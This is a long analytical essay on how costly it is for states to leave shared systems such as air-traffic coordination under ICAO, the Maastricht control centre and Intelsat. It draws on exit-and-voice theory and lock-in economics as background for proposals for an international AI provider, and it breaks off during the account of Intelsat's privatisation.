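# Indispensable shared infrastructure and the cost of leaving it: from air traffic control to an international AI provider

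## What it costs to leave a shared system, and why that cost matters

States do much of their daily business over systems that they share with other states and that somebody else operates. A state that dislikes how an operator behaves is usually legally free to stop using its system, but stopping may do the state too much harm to be practical. France faced this problem in May 2018, when Donald Trump announced that the United States was pulling out of the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposing sanctions. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) recounts that many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in the United States, and that they mattered largely because of the American position in the global financial network. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, replied that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the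 planet".

France could protest, and the *Financial Times* reported on 9 May that the European Union would seek exemptions. But France could not leave the network that gave the penalties their force without unbearable losses, because its banks and exporters needed that network for trade unrelated to Iran. Le Maire did not announce that France would leave. A state in France's position seldom would, so observers can only infer a wish to leave from protests like his.

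Four shared systems have become so difficult to leave that hardly any state does. International air-traffic coordination rests on the Chicago Convention of 1944 and on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency whose standards let an aircraft pass from one country's controllers to the next. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks founded in 1973, carries the messages banks use to instruct one another to move money. The United States military runs GPS, a constellation of satellites whose signal anyone with a receiver can use for free. The root of the domain name system is the short master list that tells computers where to find the directories for internet endings such as .com and .fr. An international AI provider would be a body through which several states develop frontier AI and supply it to themselves. None exists, but proposals for one raise the same question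 of how difficult it would be to leave.

### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for France's predicament comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what customers and members do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. A state exits a shared system when it stops relying on it, even if it keeps its seat on the council that runs the system for years afterwards. Voice covers votes, money, appointments, lawsuits and protest. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and so gives voice some time to work.

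Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice, the pressure customers put on an organization by complaining. His example was the Nigerian railway, which went on giving poor service although lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The shippers who minded most, and who would have made the most trouble for the management, moved their goods by road. The management hardly felt the loss because public money covered it, and the remaining customers were the least inclined to complain.

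Hirschman also claims that voice is weak without a credible threat to leave, because managers can ignore complaints from people who will stay whatever happens. He recognized that the option to leave also makes members less willing to develop a voice, even as it makes the voice they have more effective.

Which effect is stronger depends on who can leave and on whether the operator needs what they take with them. An operator that collects no fees from a member and doesn't depend on it for anything else loses nothing when it leaves. The worst case may well be an intermediate cost of leaving, which only the richest members can afford. The remaining members then cannot credibly threaten to leave, and they have lost their best advocates.

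### Why users stay where they are

Hirschman took the cost of leaving largely as given. Economists have since traced much of it to two sources, network effects and switching costs.

A telephone is worth more to its owner the more other people have one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, put this into a simple model. A customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer in itself, y is the number of users the customer expects it to have, and v is the extra value those users bring. Each additional user raises v, though by less and less. Suppose two networks offer the same service and cannot connect to each other. Both can keep customers only if

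p₁ − v(y₁) = p₂ − v(y₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are their prices. The larger network can therefore charge more than the smaller one by exactly v(y₁) − v(y₂), without being any better at the job.

In this model, if customers expect a seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does come to dominate. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility with smaller rivals, even where compatibility would leave everyone together better off. Both results suggest that a state would struggle to build a parallel system, meaning an alternative that runs beside the shared one. Few others will join a system that they expect to stay small, and the incumbent has reason to refuse the connection that would make its size irrelevant. However, the shape of v means that the early members of a parallel system add the most value, so one of respectable size may already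 provide most of what the larger system does. The model covers a single period and firms selling to consumers, so it can suggest how states would behave but is not evidence that they behave that way.

Users could avoid the problem by moving together, if they could coordinate. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, lists ways they fail: they split among several alternatives, or they settle on an inferior one because it did well in the past, and agreeing on a common standard can be very slow when they prefer different ones.

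Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that many supposed network externalities are effects that ownership and contracts can handle, and that the literature has modelled the idea badly and applied it too widely. Klemperer thinks their wider doubt about the importance of network effects is probably a minority view. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about ordinary markets, ownership and contracts look less dependable between governments, because a state that breaks a contract with another state rarely faces a court that can make it pay.

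In Klemperer's account, switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to make it again for another, as when someone closes a bank account and opens a new one or learns a different software package. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey published the following year in the *Handbook of Industrial Organization*, separate learning costs from transactional ones. (This Farrell is Joseph, an economist; the Farrell who wrote on sanctions is Henry, a political scientist.) A customer who has learned a second system can return to the first without learning it again, whereas a transactional cost, such as that of returning rented equipment, recurs with every switch. So a state that has trained its people on an alternative faces lower switching costs from then on, even if it returns to the shared system, provided that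 it keeps up the skill.

Researchers have theorized about these costs more often than they have tried to measure them. One study reviewed by Farrell and Klemperer found that United States federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to stay with their existing vendor, even after accounting for other reasons to prefer it. Another estimated that switching between Norwegian banks cost about 4 percent of the customer's loan. Farrell and Klemperer note that the studies attempting such direct measurements treat customers as short-sighted. That assumption is a poor fit for a government planning a satellite programme.

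Farrell and Klemperer also explain why lock-in can be harmless in principle. In their simplest model, two identical firms sell to one buyer over two periods, and the buyer pays s to change firms. In the second period, the firm that already has the buyer can charge just under c₂ + s, where c₂ is what the service costs its rival to provide. Both firms expect this, so they compete in the first period by selling at s below cost, and over the two periods the buyer pays no more than the service costs. Farrell and Klemperer add that things do not usually work so well. States could similarly negotiate for votes, guarantees or cheap terms before they join, while they can still go elsewhere. A state that joins after everybody else has little of that bargaining power.

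### The cost of exit

These pieces fit into one inequality. Let V be what the service is worth to a member in a year, and let A be the yearly value of its outside option, the best alternative it would have if it left. Let S be the switching cost, spread over a stated number of years, and let d be the yearly burden that the operator imposes, whether in fees, intrusions or political demands. A member that stays gets V − d. A member that leaves gets A − S. Staying is at least as good as long as V − d ≥ A − S, which rearranges to

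d ≤ V − A + S.

The right-hand side is the cost of leaving, which is also the largest burden an operator can impose before a member that calculates correctly leaves.

In an invented example, the shared system is worth V = 100 to a member, the alternative is worth A = 90, and switching costs S = 15. The cost of exit is 100 − 90 + 15 = 25. At a burden of 20 the member stays, because it keeps 80 and would have only 75 if it left. At a burden of 30 it would keep only 70 by staying, so it leaves.

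Only 10 of the 25 comes from the shared system being better than the alternative. The other 15 is the cost of switching. A state that had used the alternative from the start would not bear that cost and would be getting 90. So a member that carries a burden between 10 and 25 would have done better never to join, but it still stays. Farrell and Klemperer's second-period price is the special case in which the rival service is just as good, so V equals A and the operator's hold equals the switching cost.

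The annual cost of exit depends on the period over which a government spreads the cost of moving. If S is a single outlay of 75, it comes to 15 a year over five years but 5 a year over fifteen, which lowers the total annual cost of exit from 25 to 15. Two governments with identical systems and grievances could therefore reach opposite decisions because one plans further ahead.

Network effects change A, the value of the alternative. An alternative worth 90 to a member who leaves alone might be worth 97 if a dozen others left too, and the cost of exit would then be 18. A threat of collective exit, in which several members leave together and take money, inputs or users that the operator needs, can therefore be credible even when a lone member's threat would be a bluff.

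The inequality is simple accounting, and it holds only for a member that can put figures on all four quantities. Governments know V and A roughly at best, and their ministries may disagree. Operators are unsure too, so a bluff sometimes works. Studies since 2015 have tested whether better outside options make organisations behave better in practice.

### Leaving, cut-off, and staying with a voice

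People often use "dependence" for three different situations. A state may choose to leave a shared system because staying has become more burdensome than leaving. The operator, or a government with power over the operator, may cut a state off against its will. Or a state may find leaving too expensive and stay, with whatever say the system allows it. In May 2018, American sanctions aimed to cut Iran off, while France stayed and protested, and neither had chosen to leave.

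The same invented numbers also give the damage from a cut-off. A member that carries no burden drops from 100 to 75 when it loses access, a loss of 25. A member that already carries a burden of 20 drops from 80 to 75 and loses only 5, so an operator weakens its threat of cut-off as it increases the burden. A real cut-off would probably hurt more than a planned departure because it can come without notice, before the state has had any time to build up the alternative. A would then be lower and S higher than for a state that chose its own date.

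For a state that stays, the inequality sets only the maximum burden of 25, not how much of it the operator actually takes. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* recasts Hirschman as a game in which an organisation's leaders can prevent exit by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting that policy. It is costly to them, but it wins them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. If the burden is a plain transfer to the operator and voice wins half the surplus, the invented member bears 12.5 instead of 25. On this view, a high cost of exit leaves a member exposed, but how badly it fares depends on the votes and courts inside the system.

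### Weaponized interdependence

So far the operator has resembled a firm trying to get what it can from its customers. Farrell and Newman instead examine governments that use somebody else's network to coerce other states. They start from the idea that large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. A state with political authority over the hubs can use them against others in two ways. It can gather information about its adversaries from the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and it can cut them off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the general condition as one in which an actor's position in a network that others also rely on gives it more bargaining power over them.

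In the inequality, the chokepoint effect is the threat of cut-off, which is stronger the higher the target's cost of exit. Surveillance is harder to fit into the inequality because it adds to d, but the member may not know it is happening and so cannot weigh it. A state might stay well past the point at which it would have left if it had known.

Even when everybody is on one network, a government has this power only if it also has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies can both collect information and cut others off, as long as they agree among themselves. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand another state's removal from the network. This contrast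 is the most useful part of their evidence, because American market size and military power are the same in both cases and so cannot explain it. However, Farrell and Newman offer these two histories as a test of plausibility, and they describe their evidence for similar processes in dollar clearing and supply chains as anecdotal.

Farrell and Newman are arguing against an older, more hopeful view. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the political scientists most associated with the idea of interdependence, accepted that the United States looked at first sight like the hub of global networks, but they expected the imbalance to shrink over time as other hubs appeared and filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman think the structure of networks makes the imbalance last. If alternatives grow up around a dominant system, users' outside options improve and the cost of leaving falls, even if nobody reforms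 the operator. If users keep gathering where other users already are, their outside options stay poor, and the operator keeps its hold for as long as members have no effective voice.

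## Air-traffic coordination since 1944

In November 1944, delegates from 54 countries met in Chicago to settle how civil aircraft would cross national borders after the war. They signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation on 7 December. It took effect in April 1947 and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026).

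Article 1 of the Convention recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. ICAO's members share technical standards on matters such as licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and writing flight plans. They also share a map that divides the world's airspace, oceans included, into flight information regions. In each region, one state's air-traffic controllers are responsible for serving every aircraft that passes through, and ICAO employs no controllers itself. Neighbouring states propose the regions' boundaries, and ICAO's Council, its governing body of 40 governments, approves them. ICAO also audits how well each state supervises its own aviation.

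### What one flight depends on

Suppose a Dutch airliner flies from Amsterdam to Istanbul. The airline files one flight plan in ICAO's format, and the control centres along the route receive it. Dutch controllers guide the aircraft up to 24,500 feet, where a centre at Maastricht takes over. Centres in Germany, Austria and the Balkans then pass it along, each agreeing with the next when and at what height it will cross the boundary. Pilots and controllers with different first languages use the same English phrases. In Istanbul, Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires Turkish inspectors to accept the aircraft's Dutch certificate of airworthiness and the pilots' Dutch licences, provided that the Netherlands applies at least ICAO's minimum standards.

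If the Netherlands left ICAO, its radios and radars would still work and its controllers would still know the procedures. Other EU states would still recognise Dutch certificates under EU law, but Turkey would no longer owe them recognition under the Convention. Dutch rights to overfly many countries would also be in doubt, because scheduled airlines rely on a companion agreement of 1944 that is open only to ICAO members. The Dutch government would have to negotiate replacements with each country separately. Most would probably agree, because their own airlines need Dutch airspace and Schiphol airport. A small state that few foreign airlines cross or visit would have less to offer and might get worse terms. ICAO itself would have no service to switch off, so the damage would come from other states withholding recognition.

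### Differences and denunciation

The Convention also makes membership easier for a state that dislikes a particular rule. Two-thirds of the Council can adopt a standard, but under Article 38 a state that finds it impracticable to comply can notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. When the Council amends a standard, a state that doesn't intend to follow the change has sixty days to give notice. ICAO then tells the other members. An aircraft or pilot that falls short of a standard may need permission to enter another state's airspace, which is a modest consequence. A government can therefore opt out of one rule and keep the rest, so it has less reason to leave.

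Article 95 lets a state leave the treaty altogether, or "denounce" it, on one year's notice to the United States government, which keeps the treaty's records. The Republic of China did so after its government lost the mainland to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan in 1949. It gave notice on 31 May 1950, and its departure took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1954). It ratified the Convention again on 2 December 1953 and became a full party on 1 January 1954, after two years and seven months outside.

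Nationalist China's return to the Convention seems to have involved some argument about money. In July 1953 British members of parliament asked on what basis its subscription had been set and whether it was now a fully paid member. The minister, Selwyn Lloyd, replied that this was "a very complicated subject" (Hansard, 1953). No other state appears to have denounced the Convention. Nationalist China's case shows that a state could leave and come back by ratifying again, but it is a poor guide to how an ordinary member would fare outside, because its government had just lost most of its territory.

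### Following the rules without a seat

Taiwan later lost its place against its will when the Council recognised the People's Republic as China's representative in November 1971. WIPO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* quotes a note of 15 February 1974 in which Beijing accepted the 1944 treaty and China's 1946 ratification of it. This allowed Beijing to ignore the Nationalists' departure and return.

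Taiwan's controllers still run the Taipei flight information region. They follow ICAO's standards without a vote on them and get documents through friendly governments and the industry. ICAO invited a Taiwanese delegation to its Assembly as guests in 2013 but not in 2016. When China opened northbound traffic on a route close to the middle of the Taiwan Strait in January 2018 without Taipei's agreement, Taiwan could protest but could not bring a complaint at ICAO because it had no seat there.

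Pham (2009) argued in an opinion article that Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO undermines passenger safety. That is plausible where warnings and new standards reach Taipei late, but international airlines have kept flying there for half a century. Taiwan has clearly lost its say in ICAO's decisions. It still gets most of the service because other states need its controllers to keep handling their flights, and for the same reason it would gain little by abandoning the standards.

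### Changing who controls the airspace

A state can also reject another state's control of its airspace while staying in ICAO. On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar had no flight information region of its own. Its airspace lay inside Bahrain's, so Bahraini controllers handled the routes Qatar's airport depended on. ICAO helped arrange extra routes over the Gulf that summer, and Qatar then brought a case to the Council under Article 84, which covers disputes about the treaty.

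The four states objected that the dispute was really about terrorism and interference in their affairs, which an aviation body could not judge. The Council decided that it could hear the case, and the four appealed to the International Court of Justice. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) records its ruling in Qatar's favour that the Council could decide the aviation part of a wider dispute. That ruling took almost three years, and the Gulf states settled their quarrel in January 2021, before the Council had decided who was right. Qatar's separate request for a Doha region brought a more lasting gain. The Council agreed to the region in principle in 2021, and Qatari controllers took over the first part of it in September 2022. Bahrain no longer controls Qatar's airspace, though Qatar is still exposed if its neighbours close their own.

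Indonesia's dispute with Singapore was quieter and lasted much longer. Since the 1940s Singapore's region had included airspace over Indonesia's Riau Islands, which many Indonesians saw as an affront to their sovereignty. An agreement the two governments signed in January 2022 moved that airspace into Jakarta's region in March 2024. But Indonesia delegated control of the parts nearest Singapore back to Singapore for 25 years, up to 37,000 feet, because aircraft there are mostly climbing from or descending to Singapore's airport. Indonesia gained formal authority over the airspace and the right to reconsider the arrangement, though most of its day-to-day dependence on Singapore remained.

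### Russia since 2022

Russia has gone further than any other large member in breaking with the rules without leaving. Before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines flew hundreds of leased Airbus and Boeing aircraft, many of them on Bermuda's register. Sanctions then forced the owners to end the leases. Russia's aviation authority counted more than 700 terminated leases, according to Airways, an aviation magazine. Just before 13 March, Bermuda suspended its approval of the aircraft because sanctions had left it "unable to confidently approve these aircraft as being airworthy", FlightGlobal reported. Russia put the aircraft on its own register and kept flying them. By 13 September, 560 were on both registers, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

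Article 18 forbids dual registration because an aircraft registered in two states has no single authority that clearly answers for its safety. ICAO (2022) reported in June that its Council had taken up the matter. ICAO had already notified its members of a "significant safety concern", the most serious warning its audit programme issues, and given Russia 90 days to resolve it. ICAO made the warning public on 15 September with a red flag on its website. An ICAO spokesman, Anthony Philbin, said that such flags were not a punishment and that each state would decide how to use the information. The European Union had already barred 21 Russian airlines on safety grounds in April, and Russian media reported in May that even China was turning away aircraft with two registrations.

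Russia disputed the flag at ICAO's Assembly, the meeting of all members, in 2025. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) objects that ICAO raised the flag for political reasons and without a new on-site inspection. It also objects that the flag covers all of Russian airworthiness, although thousands of aircraft have only a Russian registration. It gives Russia's accident rate for 2020–2024 as 1.6 per million departures, against an average of 2.0 for all members. The complaint about breadth is fair, but the one about inspection is weaker because ICAO could learn that hundreds of aircraft were on two registers without visiting Russia.

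Vladimir Kovalsky, the head of Russia's own regulator, said that inspectors had temporarily grounded more than 480 aircraft in 2023–2025, about half the national fleet, and that they still commonly found records of maintenance nobody had done. His remarks appear in *Неисправные самолеты массово допускают к рейсам в России* (2026), an article by the independent Russian outlet Holod, which also cites a worst-case official forecast that 109 foreign aircraft will go out of service by 2030. Moscow is trying to build replacements, and Euronews' *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026) reported in November that passengers would help pay for them. But most of these problems come from the loss of Western parts and technical support, which ICAO never supplied.

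Russian airlines have been returning to compliance by taking aircraft off Bermuda's register. They removed 43 in 2025, mostly by paying the owners through insurance settlements. Aeroflot's group said that 303 of its 349 aircraft no longer had a double registration, according to www1.ru's *Russian airlines removed 43 aircraft from the Bermuda registry in 2025* (2026). Airlines have a reason to settle, since a foreign court could otherwise let the owner seize the aircraft when it lands abroad. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Bermuda Aircraft Registry* (2026), updated on 3 September, still lists about 250 aircraft with Russian operators, and about two-thirds of them also have Russian registration marks.

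Russia has also lost influence. It failed to win re-election to the Council in 2022, and Aerolatin News' *ICAO Assembly elects new Council Member States for three-year term* does not list it among the ten states "of chief importance in air transport". It failed again in 2025. When the Council grew from 36 to 40 seats, the Assembly elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the new seats on 20 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Russia did not stand. Ukraine's government attributed this to pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European partners, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ відмовилася від балотування до Ради ІСАО завдяки спільній позиції України*, though it had an interest in claiming the success. Russia's foreign ministry said only that it hoped the larger Council would be more professional and effective,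 according to RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026).

The Council has also ruled against Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case in March 2022. Russia stopped taking part in June 2024, saying it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations under international air law. ICAO (2025) described this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between members. On 30 June, at the two governments' request, the Council ordered Russia to negotiate reparations.

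Russia appealed the decision to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025 and filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. Under Article 86, the appeal suspends the Council's decision. One issue, raised by Pezzano (2026) in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, is whether a state that starts a war can rely on Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in wartime. If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the main penalty the Convention provides against a state is suspension of its vote.

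ICAO has been no more forceful with other members. Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, and FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, complained that Iran had faced no consequences at ICAO. After North Korea kept jamming satellite-navigation signals and didn't answer the Council's letters, the Council agreed in 2025 to report the infraction to the Assembly, according to ICAO. In September 2026, after Ukraine warned ICAO that Russian airspace was dangerous, Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Russia's aviation authority, said ICAO "can only recommend" when asked whether it could close the airspace, according to Vesti.az's *Росавиация* (2026).

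Yadrov had a stake in that answer, but he was right about the law. ICAO can publish warnings, hear disputes and deny a government influence. It can't ground an aircraft or close a country's airspace, because it controls neither. Its members therefore have little to fear from ICAO itself, even if they would lose a lot by leaving the common rules.

### The Maastricht centre

The centre that took control of the Dutch airliner at 24,500 feet belongs to Eurocontrol, which six European states founded under a 1960 treaty to control their upper airspace jointly. France and the United Kingdom nevertheless kept control of theirs. The Maastricht centre opened in 1972 and now controls the upper airspace of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany, where it handled more than 1.8 million flights in 2019. Eurocontrol employs the controllers and runs the equipment. If the controllers stopped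 work, airlines would have to reroute or cancel flights within hours.

The four states govern the centre under a 1986 agreement. Their representatives meet in a coordination group to settle a common position on matters such as the budget and the level of service. Decisions need the consent of all four, so Germany cannot outvote Luxembourg, but any one government can block a reform that the other three want. Each state remains responsible for its own airspace under the Chicago Convention and has in effect hired Eurocontrol to do the work.

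A state could therefore take back control of its upper airspace without leaving ICAO, by assigning it to its national controllers. This would be easiest for Germany, whose air-traffic company already controls the rest of the country's upper airspace from Karlsruhe. Belgium and the Netherlands have national controllers only for the lower levels, so they would need new equipment and several years of training, because controllers must qualify for the particular sectors they work. Luxembourg's controllers handle little beyond the traffic around its airport, so it would almost certainly have to hire a neighbour to do the work.

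None of the four states has left. If Germany left, the centre would lose a large share of its traffic and the others would have to cover the centre's fixed costs, so a German threat to leave would be credible. Luxembourg could not make a credible threat to leave, but it is protected by its veto.

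## Intelsat, 1964–2001: a shared satellite system that members stopped needing

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, which relayed telephone calls and television pictures between ground stations in different countries. Unlike ICAO, which has no service to switch off, Intelsat owned its satellites, and the member states owned Intelsat, mostly through their telephone authorities. In the early years, a member that disliked how Intelsat worked had no alternative. Over the next three decades many members found alternatives, and in 2001 the members turned the operator into a private company.

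### The interim terms of 1964

Although the United States could have built the system alone, in 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to set up a global system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a possible template for a multinational AI project, attributes this choice mainly to the Cold War. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and to reach developing countries before they turned communist. It also feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

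European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc and took the best terms they could get. Those terms, signed in Washington on 20 August 1964, appear in the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member received a quota, based on estimates of its telephone traffic, which set its share of the costs and its votes on the governing committee. COMSAT, voting for the United States, had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but the quotas in the treaty's annex add up to 100 only with 61.0.

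New members could together take no more than 17 percent, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share, initially 61.0 percent, could therefore never fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent (Forethought gives 50.5). If it had started at 60.1 percent, the minimum would have been 49.9 percent, and the United States could have lost its majority.

The committee settled ordinary matters by majority, so COMSAT could carry them with its own votes. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the vote. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days, that requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some decisions needed to get the first global system running. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent. The European bloc, with 30.5 percent,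 could therefore delay the programme but could not stop it if those three countries supported it. Forethought notes that the committee took most decisions unanimously. This may reflect goodwill, or the Europeans may have seen little point in forcing votes they would lose.

A member could leave on three months' notice, once it had settled its debts and its part of contracts already placed, but it would have had no other satellite to use. The American government also tried to limit the growth of undersea cables, a substitute for satellites, by pressing AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables wherever either would do.

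### The promise to renegotiate

In return for accepting these terms, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate them. Under Article IX, the committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The new terms had to protect members' investments and give every party a chance to help set general policy. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position. According to Forethought, the United States accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions, particularly which type of satellite to build.

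Article XV weakened the promise by keeping the interim terms in force until permanent ones replaced them. The United States therefore lost nothing by a delay, and its negotiators had wanted to prolong the interim period as long as they could. The conference opened on time, in February 1969. Governments had hoped to have the new terms in force by the start of 1970, but they did not agree on a text until May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

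The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) ended COMSAT's control. COMSAT stayed on as a contractor for six years, until 1979, while a director general and an international staff took over management. A new Assembly gave each state one vote. On the Board of Governors, which ran the system, votes were still weighted by use, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of them.

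The board could pass a decision with the support of either four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second, so it had lost its guaranteed veto.

Article IX probably helped the weaker members mostly through timing, because it forced a discussion of new terms when Europe had more to bargain with than in 1964. It gave them a date and a minimum agenda. Without it, they would have had to ask for new terms in a committee where the United States held a majority, or leave. But Article IX did not require a 40 percent cap or COMSAT's removal, and the United States had reasons to concede something even without the clause. It needed other countries' consent to build ground stations on their territory, and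 a system that looked like an American imposition would have undermined the system's Cold War purpose. A single case is not enough to tell how much the clause and these other reasons each contributed.

### Permission to use another satellite

The members fought hardest over whether they could have their own satellites. No article of the 1964 agreement forbade this, although Forethought describes regional systems as disallowed under the interim terms. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz, 1986), a legal study of Intelsat's rivals, traces the restriction to the preamble, which referred to a "single global" system, and to spoken exchanges between negotiators. Some in Europe read the preamble as only a statement of intent.

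Geostationary satellites soon weakened the case for a single system. Planners had thought they might need twenty to fifty satellites moving across the sky in low orbits, and most of the world would have had to help pay for and schedule them. Early Bird, which Intelsat launched in April 1965, stayed above a fixed point on the equator, and three such satellites could cover the globe. A group of neighbouring countries could now hope to serve itself with one or two.

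At the conference the United States proposed that members promise not to set up or use any other system for international public traffic. A group of countries led by France refused. They thought too few of Intelsat's contracts went outside the United States, and feared losing control over their own communications. The United States also weakened its position by planning separate satellites for its domestic traffic.

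The result was Article XIV. A member that wanted its own satellites for domestic traffic had to consult the board only about technical interference, and military systems were exempt. A member that wanted to carry international public traffic on another system also had to consult the Assembly. It had to show that its plans would "avoid significant economic harm to the global system of INTELSAT" and would not hinder direct links through Intelsat's satellites. The Assembly then had six months to give its findings.

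Schwartz found that by 1986 Intelsat had considered six separate international systems and judged none significantly harmful. They included a European network that twenty-two countries proposed in 1979, an Arab League system and Indonesia's Palapa satellites, which also served neighbouring countries. Intelsat even cleared Algeria's use of Intersputnik, the small rival that the Soviet Union had set up in 1971.

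The board judged these cases generously. It usually asked whether the traffic would have gone over Intelsat at all. It decided that the Arab states would otherwise have used land lines, and that distances within Europe were too short for a satellite to make economic sense. When the United States and Canada wanted to carry cross-border traffic on their domestic satellites, the board accepted that Intelsat would have cost customers too much. Intelsat considered each system on its own, so it could approve several modest diversions even if together they took a good deal of business.

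The absence of refusals doesn't prove that the rule had no effect. Governments may have dropped plans they expected to fail, and Intelsat sometimes attached time limits to its approval. But the Assembly's findings were only recommendations, as both Intelsat and the United States agreed. Washington had said it would not be bound by a negative finding if it had met its obligations in good faith. The Assembly could expel a member that broke the treaty, though Schwartz thought it unlikely to expel the United States, because that would have wrecked Intelsat.

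Dependence on American rockets probably restrained members more than Article XIV did. France and West Germany built an experimental communications satellite, Symphonie, but had to ask the United States to launch it. The United States agreed on condition that they not use it commercially, and Symphonie flew in December 1974. The episode strengthened the argument in Europe for an independent launcher, and the first Ariane rocket flew five years later, giving European governments a way to launch satellites without American help.

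### Private rivals and undersea cables

After defending the single system for twenty years, the United States licensed competitors. Between March 1983 and May 1984, five American companies applied to offer satellite links to Europe or Latin America. President Reagan decided on 28 November 1984 that separate systems were in the national interest, and the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), conditionally approved them in July 1985. It allowed the companies to sell or lease capacity to businesses and broadcasters but not to connect it to the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's largest source of traffic. Regulators loosened that restriction in stages and dropped it in the 1990s. One of the applicants, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in June 1988.

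Intelsat's pricing let such companies undercut it on busy routes. Article V required the same rate for every customer buying the same type of service, and Intelsat set its rates by dividing its total costs by total use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a circuit costs 60 to provide on a busy route such as New York to London and 140 on a quiet one, and that Intelsat has equal numbers of each. It charges everyone 100. A rival that serves only the busy route can charge 80 and make a profit. Intelsat must then either lose the busy route and charge 140 on the quiet one, or cut its single rate to 80 and lose an average of 20 per circuit.

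Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, argued that a rival system would fail the test of direct links if it caused prices to vary and so hampered universal connection. Schwartz thought this stretched the clause, which he read as guarding against systems that shut their members off from Intelsat. The applicants argued that they would take little business. One of them, International Satellite, Inc., estimated that it would divert just over 3 percent of Intelsat's traffic over five to seven years.

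Fibre-optic cables did more damage to Intelsat's telephone business than a single small rival could. The first one across the Atlantic opened in December 1988, and during the 1990s Intelsat lost calls between fixed points to fibre. The busy routes between rich countries got cables first, because a cable needs enough traffic to repay the cost of laying it. Intelsat turned to other services and to regions without cables.

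### Privatisation

Competition held down Intelsat's prices for a time. Forethought reports that rivals in rich countries forced it to cut prices, and that its rule of equal rates extended the cuts to developing countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. Even poor countries with no alternative to Intelsat therefore benefited from the competition.

The same arrangement gave the rich members less and less reason to keep Intelsat going, since they were holding down prices for others through an organisation they needed less each year. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less use for the goodwill. Forethought's short account of the privatisation attributes the decision largely to this loss of support among developed countries.

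Intelsat's biggest users kept complaining, unlike the shippers in Hirschman's railway example, who stopped once they had moved their goods to the roads. Intelsat's users could send their traffic elsewhere and keep their votes. The United States could also use its domestic market to put pressure on Intelsat. The ORBIT Act, which Congress passed in March 2000, required the FCC to limit Intelsat's business in the United States unless it became an independent private company.

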